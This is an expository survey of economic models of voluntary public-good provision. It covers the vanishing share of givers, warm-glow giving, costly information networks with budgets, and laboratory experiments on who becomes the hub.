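Other people's gifts work like extra wealth, except that person i can't spend them on private consumption. The *Engel slope* is the extra amount of the public good a person wants per extra dollar of their own wealth plus others' gifts. Both goods are normal if the slope is between 0 and 1. With a slope of 1/2, someone who gives cuts their own gift by only 50 cents when others give a dollar more. In the earlier models with constant costs, the cut was one for one, which is why many different divisions of the work could be equilibria, whereas here there is only one equilibrium.

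Suppose Ana has $100, Ben $80, Carl $50 and Dora $30, and all of them listen to the same local radio station. Each has utility √(xG), where x is private consumption and G is the station's funding, so each wants to split the total of their own money and the others' gifts equally between the two. In equilibrium, Ana gives $40 and Ben gives $20. Counting the other's gift, each has $120 to divide and wants the station to have $60, which it does. Carl's $50 and the station's $60 add up to $110, so he would want the station to have only $55. He therefore gives nothing, and neither does Dora.

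Ana and Ben both end up with $60 for themselves, although Ana started with $20 more. This is true of givers in general if everybody has the same tastes. Write f for the amount of the public good a person wants at each level of resources. A giver's resources must then be f⁻¹(G), and what remains for private consumption is

$$w^* = f^{-1}(G) - G,$$

which is the same for every giver. People with more than w* give everything above it, and people with less give nothing. Andreoni and Kanbur (2007), in *Twenty surprising years of BBV*, list this equal consumption among the model's surprises.

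A transfer between givers changes neither total giving nor anyone's private consumption, as long as nobody loses more than they were giving. If Ana hands Ben $10, she gives $10 less to the public good and he gives $10 more.

Larger transfers can change who gives. If the four neighbours shared their $260 equally, each would have $65 and give $13. The number of givers would rise from two to four, but the station would receive $52 instead of $60.

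### Why the share of givers vanishes

Andreoni (1988), in *Privately provided public goods in a large economy*, showed that the share of people who give falls to zero as the population grows. Total giving rises to a finite limit and average giving falls to zero, as Kotchen (2007), in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods for Bads*, restates the other main results. These limits rest on the following conditions:

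- Both goods are normal, and no one's Engel slope exceeds some fixed number α below 1.
- People have the same tastes, or there are only a few kinds of taste relative to the size of the population.
- Wealth has an upper limit. As the group grows, some fixed share of people remains within any given distance of that limit, but no fixed share is exactly at it. This holds if each new person's wealth comes from the same continuous distribution.

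The textbook section *Altruism, Free Riding, and Crowding Out of Private Charity* sets out the model for people with the same tastes. The bound on the Engel slope limits total giving. Someone with exactly the threshold wealth w* has resources of w* + G and wants G of the public good. Because nobody wants to spend more than a fraction α of their resources on it, G is at most α(w* + G), so

$$G \le \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\,w^*.$$

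The threshold is below the highest wealth in the group, since otherwise nobody would give. With α = 1/2, total giving therefore cannot exceed the wealth of the richest person, and average giving tends to zero.

The threshold must also rise towards the highest wealth as the population grows. Suppose the highest wealth is $100,000 and the threshold stays at $90,000. Everyone with more than $95,000 would then give at least $5,000. The number of such people grows in proportion to the population, so total giving would eventually exceed its limit. The threshold therefore approaches $100,000, and the share of people above it tends to zero.

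The third condition is necessary. If a tenth of the population had exactly $100,000 each and everyone else had at most $50,000, the richest tenth would all give in any group larger than ten.

When tastes differ, the people who continue to give need not be the richest. In *Identifying the free riders*, Andreoni and McGuire (1993) rank people by how much others must give before each person stops giving. Someone with $100 who wants to spend half of their resources on the public good stops when others give $100. Someone with $50 who wants to spend three quarters on it stops only when others give $150. In a large population with a few kinds of taste, the people who still give are the richest of whichever kind has the highest stopping point.

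### Wealth spread evenly from 0 to 1

Suppose n people have the same utility as the radio listeners, √(xG), and their wealth is spread evenly from 0 to 1, where 1 stands for $100,000. For this utility, f⁻¹(G) is 2G, so the threshold equals total giving. Call it X. A fraction 1 − X of the population is above the threshold, and these people give (1 − X)/2 on average. Therefore

$$X = \frac{n(1-X)^2}{2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad X = \frac{n+1-\sqrt{2n+1}}{n}.$$

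| People | Givers | Share who give | Total giving | Average per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13 | 13% | $86,800 | $868 |
| 10,000 | 140 | 1.4% | $98,600 | $9.86 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,413 | 0.14% | $99,900 | $0.10 |

The number of givers grows roughly with the square root of the population, whereas the upper limit on that number in Galeotti and Goyal's theorem stays fixed. Under the conditions above, the number of givers has to grow because each gift shrinks towards zero while total giving does not.

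Suppose everyone has $50,000, which leaves the group's total wealth unchanged. Each person gives $50,000/(n + 1), so everybody gives, however large the group is. With 100 people, each gives $495. With 10,000, each gives $5, and the total is just under $50,000. Links cost nothing in either case, so the vanishing share of contributors in the table comes entirely from differences in wealth.

Very small differences in wealth are enough to stop some people from giving. If wealth levels are evenly spaced from the poorest person to the richest, everyone in a group of 100 gives only if the poorest has at least about 98% as much as the richest. In a group of 10,000, the poorest must have at least about 99.98% as much.

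Differences in taste have the same effect. Kotchen calculates the equilibrium for 200 people who each have $100. When everyone puts equal weight on private consumption and the public good, all 200 give. When the weight on private consumption varies at random between 0.4 and 0.6, only 20 give, but total giving rises from $99.50 to $136.10. Wider ranges raise the total further, while the number of givers stays between 17 and 20.

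Whether the law of the few holds in the equal-wealth case depends on how large a gift has to be to count. All 10,000 people are active, but nobody gives more than $5. Because total giving is limited, the share who give at least some fixed amount vanishes whether or not people are equally rich, as in Kinateder and Merlino's result for players who differ in cost or taste. (The count of network contributors does not apply, because nobody needs a link.)

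The group also gives far too little. With this utility, half of all wealth goes to the public good in every efficient division. For the 10,000 people in the table, that would be $250 million instead of the $98,600 they give.

Because so few people give, making a rich giver richer can help everyone. Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2019), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, describe this result and credit it to Cornes and Sandler. Suppose Ana has $220 and 100 other people have $100 each. Ana gives $110 and the others give nothing. If each of them hands Ana $1, she has $320 and gives $160. Each of the others loses a dollar, but the station gains $50, and everyone is better off. This works only if they act together, since one person's dollar would raise Ana's gift by just 50 cents.

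### Giving in practice

Andreoni argued that the model fails to match even the broadest facts about charity and has "little, if any, predictive power". Vesterlund reports in *Why Do People Give?* that 90% of US households gave to charity in 2000. Andreoni and Payne (2013) report in *Charitable Giving* that individual giving in the US stayed at around 2% of disposable income between 1970 and 2010. The model predicts that in a country of that size, only a tiny share of people give and giving per person is almost zero.

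In the example above, only 13% give even in a group of 100, so the share giving to each charity would still be low if people supported many separate charities, each of which matters to a much smaller group. Giving is also not confined to the rich. Andreoni and Payne note that religious organisations receive more than any other kind of charity, and that these gifts come largely from people with lower incomes. Many people give a little and a few give a lot, so a small share of givers accounts for much of the total.

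Andreoni concluded that a realistic model must include motives other than concern for the total. *Impure altruism and donations to public goods* (Andreoni, 1990) adds *warm glow*, the value people place on the act of giving. Someone else's gift is then no longer a perfect substitute for one's own, and transfers between givers are no longer neutral.

A small warm glow can make a large difference. Suppose everyone has the same wealth and utility ln x + ln G + 0.02 ln g, where the last term is the warm glow from one's own gift. Without that term, preferences are the same as in the earlier examples.

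| People | Share of wealth given without warm glow | With warm glow |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.99% | 2.9% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 1.97% |
| No limit | 0% | 1.96% |

Everyone now gives, even if their wealth differs, because the first cent a person gives is worth more to them than any other use of that cent. The result depends on this strong assumption. Many people might enjoy giving but still stop once others have given enough.

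*Andreoni-Mcguire Algorithm and the Limits of Warm-Glow Giving* extends the ranking by stopping points to such people. In a large economy, the only people who give are those who behave as though they cared only about the act of giving. In the paper's numerical example, concern for the total provides a third of the incentive to give a little more in a group of 100, but only about 0.5% in a group of 10,000. Warm glow can therefore explain why many people give in a large population only if many would give regardless of how much others gave.

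If everyone has a finite stopping point, government funding of the same good replaces private gifts dollar for dollar in a large economy. A later version of the same paper adds that government funding replaces no private gifts if a sizeable share of people never stop giving.

Echazu and Nocetti (2015), in *Charitable giving*, defend altruism as an explanation for giving. They consider goods that many recipients each need in a fixed amount, such as a mosquito net or a treatment for malnutrition. As long as some people still have no net, another gift can provide one, however many nets other donors have paid for. Having many donors therefore need not make another gift almost worthless, as it does when all gifts add to a single total.

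People may also give to make up for harm they cause, for example by buying carbon offsets. Kotchen returns to the group of 200 people with $100 each and supposes that every dollar of private consumption destroys a dollar's worth of the public good. With the widest range of tastes he considers, 151 people give, compared with 19 when consumption does no harm. Gifts average about $50 per person, but nearly all of this repairs the damage, leaving an average net contribution of 39 cents.

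## Budgets and income effects when links cost money

When a public good reaches everyone for free, only the people with the most to spare still give in a large population. When people have to pay for access, a budget can have the opposite effect, because a link that delivers more than it costs leaves its owner with something to spare, some of which may go into producing more of the good. In *Free Riding in Networks* (preprint 2021; *European Economic Review* 2023), Kinateder and Merlino find that the law of the few then holds only for the core.

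### One budget, three uses

Each player divides wealth w_i between the public good, private consumption and links:

$$x_i + p_i y_i + \eta_i k = w_i.$$

As in the earlier network models, x_i is the player's output and η_i is the number of links the player pays for. Here, output costs 1 per unit and private consumption, y_i, costs p_i per unit. Utility depends on y_i and on access, X_i, and flow is one-way.

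Wealth can also represent time. Someone with a free evening can look things up and post them, read what others have posted, or do something else. The price p_i can differ between people because someone with a higher wage gives up more income for each hour spent.

If S_i is what player i gets through links, adding it to both sides of the budget gives

$$X_i + p_i y_i = w_i - \eta_i k + S_i, \qquad X_i \ge S_i.$$

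The right-hand side, which Kinateder and Merlino call net social income, is what the player can in effect spend on the two goods. It equals the budget from the model with free access, less the cost of links. The Engel slope now refers to net social income. They allow any slope from 0 to 1, and a slope of 0 corresponds to Galeotti and Goyal's model.

### Why large producers link to each other

Like identical players, players who each produce more than k link to each other because a link lets each one replace output that costs more than k. With a budget, the saving also leaves them more to spend on private consumption.

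This holds even if their tastes differ greatly. Two large producers could remain unlinked when effort costs differed, but here everyone pays the same price for a unit of the public good.

A link to someone who produces exactly k saves only as much as it costs, so Kinateder and Merlino again require equilibria to be sociable, meaning that indifferent players form the link. They prove that if k is no higher than the largest stand-alone amount, every sociable equilibrium has a core of large producers who all link to each other. Everyone else links to some core members or to nobody. In a strict equilibrium, the links of those outside the core are also nested, because everybody links to the largest producers first. If k is higher than every stand-alone amount, nobody forms a link.

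### A ceiling on the core

Suppose that nobody's wealth exceeds ω, however large the group becomes. A player in a core of m members pays for m − 1 links and produces more than k. These two items alone cost more than mk, and the player can't spend more than ω, so

$$m < \frac{\omega}{k}.$$

The right-hand side does not depend on n, so the core's share of the group tends to zero. (In a sociable equilibrium, core players may produce exactly k, so m could equal ω/k if they spent nothing on private consumption.)

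The same ceiling applies to network contributors. Nobody pays for a link to someone who produces less than k, so everyone who receives a link belongs to the core.

The ceiling holds here because the members of a large core could not afford all the links, whereas in Galeotti and Goyal's theorem it holds because a large core would produce more than its members want. The argument's only restriction on output outside the core is that nobody there produces more than k.

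### How a link can pay for more output

Suppose everyone has wealth of 10 and the same utility as the radio listeners, √(Xy), which gives an Engel slope of 1/2. Private consumption costs 1 per unit, and a link costs 4. Someone with no links makes 5 units of the public good and spends the remaining 5 of their wealth on private consumption.

Suppose Ana supplies 5 units of the public good and everyone else links to her. Ben pays 4 for his link and gets the benefit of her 5 units, so his resources rise from 10 to 11. He now wants 5.5 units of each good, so he adds 0.5 units of the public good himself. His payoff is 5.5, compared with 5 for Ana and 5 if he worked alone. Nobody would pay 4 for a link to Ben's half unit. Ana receives none of it, so she has no reason to cut back.

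| Players | Hub's output | Output of each spoke | Total output | Hub's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 91% |
| 10 | 5 | 0.5 | 9.5 | 53% |
| 100 | 5 | 0.5 | 54.5 | 9.2% |
| 10,000 | 5 | 0.5 | 5,004.5 | 0.1% |

Everyone is active in every row. The Nash equilibrium is unique apart from which player is the hub. A player who pays for no links makes 5, and one who pays for any makes at most 1, which is too little to attract a link. Players therefore link only to those who pay for none, and there can be only one such player, since two would link to each other.

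The law of the few fails more thoroughly here than in the stars with slightly different effort costs, where each spoke's output shrank towards zero. Here each spoke makes half a unit at any group size, and the spokes of the largest star make 99.9% of the total. The law holds only if we count just the core or just the network contributors, since Ana is the only member of either group. With 100 players, the other 99 make a combined 49.5 units, which are used by no one but the player who made them.

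The result does not depend on these particular numbers. If people are identical and spend a fraction α of their resources on the public good, the hub makes αw and each spoke adds

$$\alpha(\alpha w - k).$$

The term in brackets is what the link delivers minus what it costs, which is positive whenever the link is worth forming, so a spoke contributes as long as α is above zero. The same holds with a larger core, where an outsider pays for one more link than a core player and gets one more person's output. If each core player makes x, the outsider is richer by x − k and contributes α(x − k). With identical people and a positive Engel slope, everyone is therefore active in any one-way equilibrium where each core player makes more than k.

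At a link cost of 1.2, for instance, the core can have two, three or four members, and each outsider then makes 0.87, 0.35 or 0.04 units respectively. The ceiling ω/k would allow up to eight core members, but people who also spend half their resources on private consumption can't afford that many links.

If the Engel slope is zero, everyone wants the same amount of the public good, say 5 units, whatever their resources. The hub then makes all 5, and the spokes add nothing and put their whole gain from the link into private consumption. The share of active players is 1/n, as in Galeotti and Goyal's star.

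The top-ups also depend on the hub being about as rich as everyone else. If Ana has wealth W and the others still have 10, she makes W/2 and each spoke adds 3 − W/4. If W is 12 or more, the spokes add nothing, and Ana is the only active player in a group of any size.

### When an equilibrium exists

Income effects can make outsiders produce so much that they can't remain outside the core. If people spend 90% of their resources on the public good and a link still costs 4, a single hub makes 9 units. Each spoke has resources of 15, including the hub's 9 units, so it wants 13.5 units and makes the missing 4.5. Others would pay 4 to link to a spoke that makes 4.5, so the star is not an equilibrium. There is an equilibrium with a core of two, whose members make about 4.9 units each, while outsiders make about 0.8 each.

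When people differ, bringing such a person into the core may not lead to a stable outcome. The new member has to pay for links to the rest of the core and may then produce less than k. The others' resources also change, which can push someone else across the threshold. Kinateder and Merlino say that players outside the core might then produce too much and those inside it too little, so that the adjustments never end.

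They rule this out by limiting the Engel slope. A sociable equilibrium exists if the slope stays at or below a certain limit, no greater than 1, for everyone whose stand-alone amount is at least k. The limit depends on the group and has no general formula. If people have the same tastes and face the same price for private consumption, a sociable equilibrium exists for any slope between 0 and 1, even if their wealth differs.

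Steep Engel slopes guarantee a unique equilibrium on a fixed network, but not when people form costly links. In one of Kinateder and Merlino's examples, three people with wealth 10, 8 and 8 spend 99% of their resources on the public good, and a link costs 3.95. In one equilibrium, the richest person is the hub and produces 9.9 units of the public good. In another, the two poorer people form the core, and the richest links to both and produces 2 units. The equilibrium is unique when links are free or cheap enough.

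### If links work in both directions

Under two-way flow, the spokes' half units would reach Ana, and she would contribute less. Kinateder and Merlino report a stronger law of the few for two-way flow. As the population grows, the share of players who contribute significantly tends to zero, even counting those outside the core. They require contributors' Engel slopes to be strictly below 1, a condition they call sufficient in their introduction and necessary later in the paper.

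It is not hard to see why such a condition is enough. Suppose that nobody wants to spend more than a fraction α of their resources on the public good, with α below 1, and that wealth is at most ω. An active player who gets S from others has resources of at most ω + S and wants at least S units. So S cannot exceed α(ω + S), which gives

$$S \le \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\,\omega.$$

In a sociable equilibrium, all players who receive links are linked to each other, and each produces at least k. Each can receive only a limited amount from the others, so the number of these players has a ceiling that does not depend on n. Every other player with a link is linked to at least one of them, so the total output of these other players is also limited. For any ε above zero, at most a fixed number of them can therefore produce at least ε.

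As in the model without budgets, the count has to leave out people with no links. For example, someone with a wealth of 3 can't afford a link that costs 4 and makes 1.5 units alone.

The result fails when the Engel slope is exactly 1. Suppose everyone has a wealth of 7, cares only about the public good, and can form links at a cost of 4. The hub makes 7 units of the good, and each spoke pays for a link to the hub and makes 3. The hub continues to make 7 however much the spokes make, because it has nothing else to spend its wealth on. No spoke can afford a second link. This is an equilibrium in a group of any size, and everyone makes at least 3 units.

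### A limit with no equilibria behind it

With a slope of 1/2, the condition holds in the example with wealth 10 and a link cost of 4. But under two-way flow, the star breaks down almost at once.

| Players | Hub's output | Output of each spoke | Is the link worth 4? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.67 | 0.67 | Yes |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | The spokes are indifferent |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | No |

Each additional spoke adds to what the hub receives, so the hub makes less. The spokes then make more, and the hub cuts back further. With four players, the hub would make only 2 units, and nobody would pay 4 for a link to it.

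No other sociable equilibrium replaces the star in larger groups. A player who pays for η links and gets S from others makes 5 − 2η − S/2, or nothing if that is negative. A player is worth linking to only if they make at least 4, which requires them to pay for no links and receive at most 2 from others. Everyone else pays for one link and makes between 0.5 and 1. A second link would cost 4 and leave the player with far more of the public good than they want. A star with a single hub can have at most two spokes. Three spokes would make at least 1.5 units in total, which would lead the hub to make less. Each spoke would then make more, the hub would cut back again, and so on until the breakdown in the last row.

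Several hubs could coexist only if each made exactly 4 units, because otherwise one would gain by linking to another. Each hub would then receive 2 units in total from two spokes who made 1 each. The population would have to split into groups of three, which is possible with 6, 9 or 12 people but not with 4, 5, 7 or 8. Such groups form a Nash equilibrium, but not a sociable one, because each hub is indifferent about linking to another hub and does not do so.

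In this example, the stronger law holds for groups of more than three only because they have no sociable equilibria. Some of these group sizes do have Nash equilibria, in which everybody makes at least 1 unit and a third of the people are network contributors. The others have no equilibrium unless people choose at random.

The law has content in some cases. If links cost 1.2, three people can form a core in which Ana pays for a link to Ben, Ben for one to Carl, and Carl for one to Ana. Each makes 2.2 units and has access to 6.6. An outsider pays for links to all three, which leaves 6.4 for private consumption. The outsider's resources, including the 6.6 units they can access, are 13. They would want only 6.5 units, so they make nothing. Fewer links would leave them worse off, and none of the three would gain by dropping a link. This is a strict equilibrium with three active players in any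 group of three or more.

Two-way flow matters because each core player pays for one link but gets the output of two people. That leaves core players slightly richer than outsiders, who pay for all three links. Under one-way flow, each core player would pay for two links and make 1.9 units, and every outsider would add 0.35 units.

A richer hub also restores an equilibrium. If Ana has 13 and everyone else has 10, she makes 6.5 units even when links cost 4. The others want only 6.25 units, so they make nothing. Since nothing flows back to Ana, she has no reason to cut her output. With two-way flow, the law of the few holds in these two cases, but whether an equilibrium exists depends on the cost of links and how budgets are distributed.

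### When a poorer player is the hub

Under one-way flow, the same group has another equilibrium. Suppose Ben, who has 10, makes 5 units and everyone else links to him. Ana's resources are then 13 − 4 + 5 = 14. She wants 7 units, so she makes 2 herself. That is too little to attract links, so Ana is not in the core even though she is the richest person in the group. The others make 0.5 each, as before.

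For a group of 100, the two equilibria compare as follows.

| Hub | Active players | Ana's payoff | Ben's payoff | Payoff of each other player | Sum of payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 6.5 | 6.2 | 6.2 | 625 |
| Ben | 100 | 7 | 5 | 5.5 | 551 |

The share of active players is 1% in one row and 100% in the other, even though wealth, tastes and the cost of links are the same in both. Ana prefers Ben to be the hub, and everyone else prefers Ana to be the hub. The second equilibrium holds as long as Ana's wealth is no more than 17. If she had more, she would make more than 4 units as a spoke, and Ben would want to link to her.

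Kinateder and Merlino prove more generally that, when players have the same tastes and face the same prices, an outsider who links to the whole core has access to at least as much of the public good as any core player, despite producing less. The outsider can be richer or poorer than the core players. A player below a certain level of wealth is always outside the core, but they find no level above which a player is always in it.

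Low wealth can also keep the person who values the good most from becoming the hub. In another of their examples, one person would want 4 units, two others would want 3 each, and a link costs 1. If all three have 5 to spend, the first person is the hub. If the first person has only 1.5, they buy one link and make half a unit, while the other two make 1.5 units each and link to one another. Someone who looked only at output would wrongly conclude that the first person values the good least.

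A richer core usually benefits the group, because its members produce more. Kinateder and Merlino prove this when people have similar wealth and links are costly enough, but they also describe an exception. Suppose Ana has 10, Ben 9 and Carl 8, a link costs 1, and everyone again has utility √(Xy). If Ana and Ben form the core, Ana makes 3.33 and Ben 2.33, for a total of 5.67. If Ana and Carl form it, Ana makes 3.67 and Carl 1.67, for a total of 5.33. Ana makes more with Carl because he makes less than Ben would, so anyone who can afford a link only to her is better off with the poorer core.

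In the paper's example, the fourth person, Dora, has a wealth of 4 and links only to Ana. At that wealth, she would do better to link to both Ana and Ben, and she would then prefer the richer core. The example works if her wealth is 3.4, because she then links only to Ana whether Ben or Carl is in the core, and her payoff is 2.83 with Ben and 2.97 with Carl. With three or more people like Dora, the sum of payoffs is higher with the poorer core.

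### Whether links narrow or widen inequality

In a large group almost everyone is outside the core, so the effect of links on inequality depends mainly on how outsiders fare relative to one another. Kinateder and Merlino study people with the same tastes and prices, and find that the effect depends on how unequal their initial wealth is.

If people have similar wealth, they can all afford the same links, and each link adds the same amount to everyone's resources. A given amount is worth less to someone who already has more, so the gap in utility shrinks. Suppose Ana makes 5 units and a link to her costs 4, while Ben has 10 and Carl has 9.5. Ben's and Carl's payoffs are 5 and 4.75 if they work alone, and 5.5 and 5.25 if they link to Ana. The link reduces Ben's lead over Carl from 5.3% to 4.8%.

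The absolute gap stays at 0.25 because utility, √(Xy), rises in proportion to resources. The gap would shrink only if utility rose more slowly, for example if it were the logarithm of √(Xy). Taking the logarithm would not change people's choices.

If wealth differs more, some people can't afford the links that others use. Suppose Dora has 5. A link would leave her with only 1 for private consumption, so she prefers to work alone, with a payoff of 2.5. Ben's link to Ana raises his payoff from twice Dora's to 2.2 times hers.

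At a link cost of 2, Dora would link to Ana as well. Her payoff would be 3.9 and Ben's 6.5, about 1.7 times as much. This fits Kinateder and Merlino's finding that cheaper links reduce inequality over a wider range of initial wealth. A technology that makes it easier to use other people's information could therefore help poorer people most, if the core does not change much.

In the two halves of their result, Kinateder and Merlino measure inequality by utility when wealth is similar and by net social income when it is unequal. The proof for unequal wealth covers pairs in which the richer person has more links. If most people have the same links and only a few are too poor to afford them, the proof does not cover most pairs. It therefore does not establish the claim that links increase inequality between almost any two people in an unequal society.

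In Kinateder and Merlino's model without budgets, links narrow gaps caused by effort costs and widen gaps caused by tastes. With budgets, links can either narrow or widen gaps caused by wealth.

### Moving money towards the hub

A small transfer between givers changes nothing when access is free, but it can affect a third person when people pay for links. In an example from Kinateder and Merlino, Ana and Ben have 15 each, Carl has 10 and Dora has 4. A link costs 2, and flow is one-way. Dora spends 80% of her resources on the public good, while the others spend half.

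Ana and Ben form the core and make 4.33 units each. Carl links to both, and Dora links only to Ana. If Ben gives Ana 1 unit of wealth, she makes 5.33 and he makes 3.33. Ana, Ben and Carl are as well off as before, but Dora gets one more unit through her link.

Kinateder and Merlino use this effect to show that some redistribution of wealth always increases both access to the good and the sum of payoffs, unless the network is already a star. The first step is to transfer everything Ben spends on production to Ana, who then makes all 8.67 units. Nobody needs a link to Ben any more, so Ana and Carl each save the cost of one. Carl's saving also goes to Ana, who spends half of the extra 4 on the public good and makes 10.67 units in all.

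| Distribution of wealth (Ana, Ben, Carl, Dora) | Hub or core | Payoffs in the same order | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15, 15, 10, 4 | Ana and Ben | 8.7, 8.7, 7.2, 3.8 | 28.4 |
| 21.3, 10.7, 8, 4 | Ana | 10.7, 9.6, 8.0, 7.6 | 35.9 |
| 29.0, 5.5, 5.5, 3.9 | Ana | 14.5, 7.2, 7.2, 9.7 | 38.5 |
| 6.0, 6.0, 6.0, 25.9 | Dora | 9.1, 9.1, 9.1, 15.7 | 43.1 |

The second row shows the result of these transfers, and everyone gains. The third row has the highest sum possible with Ana as the hub, but Ben is worse off than at the start and Carl is slightly worse off.

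Making Dora the hub gives the highest sum of all. She starts as the poorest and makes only 0.73 units, but she spends more of any extra wealth on the public good than the others would. Although Ana, Ben and Carl give up most of their wealth, all three end up better off than at the start because Dora then makes 20.7 units. A planner who looked only at the original network would give the money to Ana or Ben instead.

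Even with the best transfers, the hub can spend part of the money on private consumption. Kinateder and Merlino show that a planner can reach the efficient outcome by lowering the hub's price for the public good and funding the subsidy with fixed taxes. Take 100 people, each with a wealth of 10 and utility √(Xy), and a link cost of 4. In the one-way equilibrium, a spoke can use 5.5 units of the public good. In the efficient star, the hub makes 302 units, so its price per unit must fall from 1 to 0.01. Each spoke pays a tax of 2.98 and the hub pays 3.96. Everybody's payoff rises to 30.2, from 5.5 for a spoke and 5 for the hub.

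These policies require the planner to know people's tastes. The planner would give Dora the money because of her taste, so anyone who wanted more money would have a reason to claim the same taste. Kinateder and Merlino suggest that a planner might learn more by asking people about their neighbours, but they leave open how to get honest answers when people can also change their links.

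## Experiments on contributing and linking

Experimenters in a laboratory set the costs of effort and links, so they know how many active players the theorem allows and can compare this with the number they observe. Most experiments on contributing and linking have used groups of four to eight people. Groups that small can't show the share of contributors vanishing, but they can show whether people come to rely on a few contributors and whether everyone else then stops contributing. A few experiments have used groups of 50 or 100.

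### Groups of four at three link costs

In *Information Acquisition and Exchange in Social Networks*, Goyal, Rosenkranz and colleagues (2015) tested the two-way model on 152 people in groups of four. Around the equilibrium, access to y units was worth y(29 − y) points. Each unit of effort cost 5 points, so the stand-alone amount ŷ was 12 units, and its cost cŷ was 60 points. A link cost k = 10, 24 or 36 points, which puts the ceiling cŷ/k at 6, 2.5 or 1.7. All four players could therefore be active at the lowest link cost, at most two at the middle one and only one at the highest. Total output should be 12 units in each case.

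Everyone played three paid rounds at each link cost, and the experimenters formed new groups at random for every round. A round lasted about two minutes. People could change their effort and links at any moment, and they saw everybody's choices and earnings. Only the choices in place when the round ended counted, and it ended at a random moment in the last 30 seconds.

The table shows averages per group. A hub here is anyone with links from at least two others.

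| Link cost | Links | Hubs | Output of each hub | Output of each other player | Total output | Total earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.8 | 1.6 | 5.1 | 2.9 | 15.2 | 659 |
| 24 | 3.8 | 1.1 | 6.6 | 3.6 | 17.6 | 623 |
| 36 | 3.7 | 1.2 | 6.3 | 4.3 | 19.5 | 612 |

Some of these results fit the theory well. The median player had access to exactly 12 units at every link cost. There were fewer links and fewer hubs at the two higher link costs than at the lowest, and hubs produced more.

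But total output was above 12 and rose with the link cost, because players who were not hubs kept producing. At the highest link cost, the theory predicts that three of the four players will produce nothing. The experiment therefore supports the theory's predictions about network contributors better than its predictions about active players.

Four people working alone would earn 576 points in total. The groups earned more, but they achieved only about half of the gain possible in the best equilibrium and earned less than they would have in even the worst one. About a quarter of the groups ended in a network with one of the predicted shapes, but hardly any also had the predicted outputs.

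### What repeated play changes

The theorem describes people who choose once, but these players could respond to one another for two minutes. Goyal and colleagues use this difference to explain the extra output. Suppose a link costs 36 points and Ana, the hub, cuts her output from 12 to 8. A link to her still saves 40 points of effort, so the three spokes keep their links and each make the missing 4 units themselves. Ana saves 20 points and now receives 12 units from the spokes. If she cut her output to 7, a link to her would save only 35 points, and the spokes would drop their links.

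With 12 units from the spokes, Ana would have no reason to produce anything if all choices were final. She keeps producing because she would otherwise lose her links. In the experiment, hubs did produce more than their best response to their neighbours' output (6.3 units instead of 4.4 at the highest link cost), while the other players produced almost exactly their best response. At that link cost, people with links from all three others earned 167 points on average, and the rest earned 151. In the one-shot equilibrium, the hub would earn 144 and each spoke 168.

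Goyal and colleagues' model of this process predicts a total of 16 units for a group with one hub at the lowest link cost, and 21.6 at the other two link costs. The observed totals were below these predictions, but they too were higher when links cost more.

Goyal and colleagues argue more generally that if the trade-off between effort and links is robust, it should also appear in games that differ from the one-shot model. This fairly defends the theory's account of why people link, but their explanation makes the law of the few less plausible for active players, because it doesn't limit the size of the group. At a link cost of 36, a hub who makes 7.2 units could have 99 spokes who make 4.8 units each. All 100 players would then be active, but only the hub would be a network contributor.

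In another set of rounds, one of the four players paid 3 points per unit instead of 5 and would have made 13 units alone. The only equilibrium is then a star with this player as the hub. The all-active star is ruled out because each spoke would have to add half a unit, and players could choose only whole units. The cost difference helped determine who became the hub, as low-cost players made up a quarter of each group but 57% of the players with links from all three others. However, it did not reduce the number of hubs or links or stop the other players from producing, and total output was again above the prediction.

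### Why people avoid becoming the hub

Rong and Houser (2015), in *Growing Stars*, tested the best-shot version of the model, in which each person either contributes or does not. Van Leeuwen, Offerman and Schram (2014), in *Competition for Status Creates Superstars*, report that stars, the predicted networks, were rare in the basic game. Stars formed more often when Rong and Houser restricted players' choices. Ties are unlikely to explain why stars were rare, since every Nash equilibrium of the best-shot game is a star when a link costs less than contributing, but players still have to settle which of them will contribute.

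Van Leeuwen and colleagues studied this problem with 320 people in fixed groups of four or eight. In each of 75 periods, everyone chose their effort and links at the same time, and flow was one-way. The first unit of the good was worth 92 points, the second 60, the third 25, the fourth 19 and each further unit at most 3. A unit cost 55 points to produce and a link cost 70. The stand-alone amount is therefore 2, and the only equilibrium of a single period is a star in which the hub makes 2 units. The hub earns 42 points, the same as a person working alone, and each spoke earns 82.

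In some groups, the experimenters also paid people 22 or 66 points for each incoming link. These rewards represented the prestige or career benefits that a prominent contributor might enjoy. Like the gifts in Galeotti and Goyal's model, they do not change the equilibrium of a single period.

| Reward per link | Group size | Stars in the last 25 periods | Predicted output of the hub | Average output of the hub | Average earnings without rewards |
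|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 9% | No stable star | 1.8 | 33 |
| 0 | 8 | 11% | No stable star | 1.8 | 39 |
| 22 | 4 | 86% | 2 | 2.2 | 61 |
| 22 | 8 | 73% | 4 | 3.5 | 82 |
| 66 | 4 | 53% | 4 | 3.6 | 60 |
| 66 | 8 | 86% | 8 | 7.1 | 68 |

Without rewards, stars were rare even after 50 periods of practice, and people earned less than the 42 points they could have earned by working alone. Typically, two or three people in a group each made 2 units, when one person doing so would have been enough.

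A hub may stop producing out of self-interest, because a player who stops loses 42 points in that period but gains 40 in every later period if another player takes over.

Envy of the free riders could have the same effect. If the hub makes 1 unit instead of 2, it loses 5 points and each spoke loses 60, because the spokes have already paid for their links. The hub is then 15 points ahead of each spoke instead of 40 behind. Even mild envy could make this cut worthwhile for the hub, although the star is a strict equilibrium for people who care only about their own points.

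Van Leeuwen and colleagues base their explanation on self-interest and limited foresight. The results without rewards fit either motive, since both lead hubs to quit. Groups could also have shared the burden by taking turns as the hub, but none managed to.

### Competition to be the hub

With rewards, people competed to be the hub. In a group of eight with a reward of 66 points per link, a challenger who makes 8 units when the hub makes 7 attracts the six other spokes and earns 160 points, compared with 133 as a spoke. If the hub makes 8, a challenger has to make 9 and would earn only 106, compared with 134 as a spoke. The hub therefore has to make 8 units to keep the position. The same reasoning gives the other predictions in the table.

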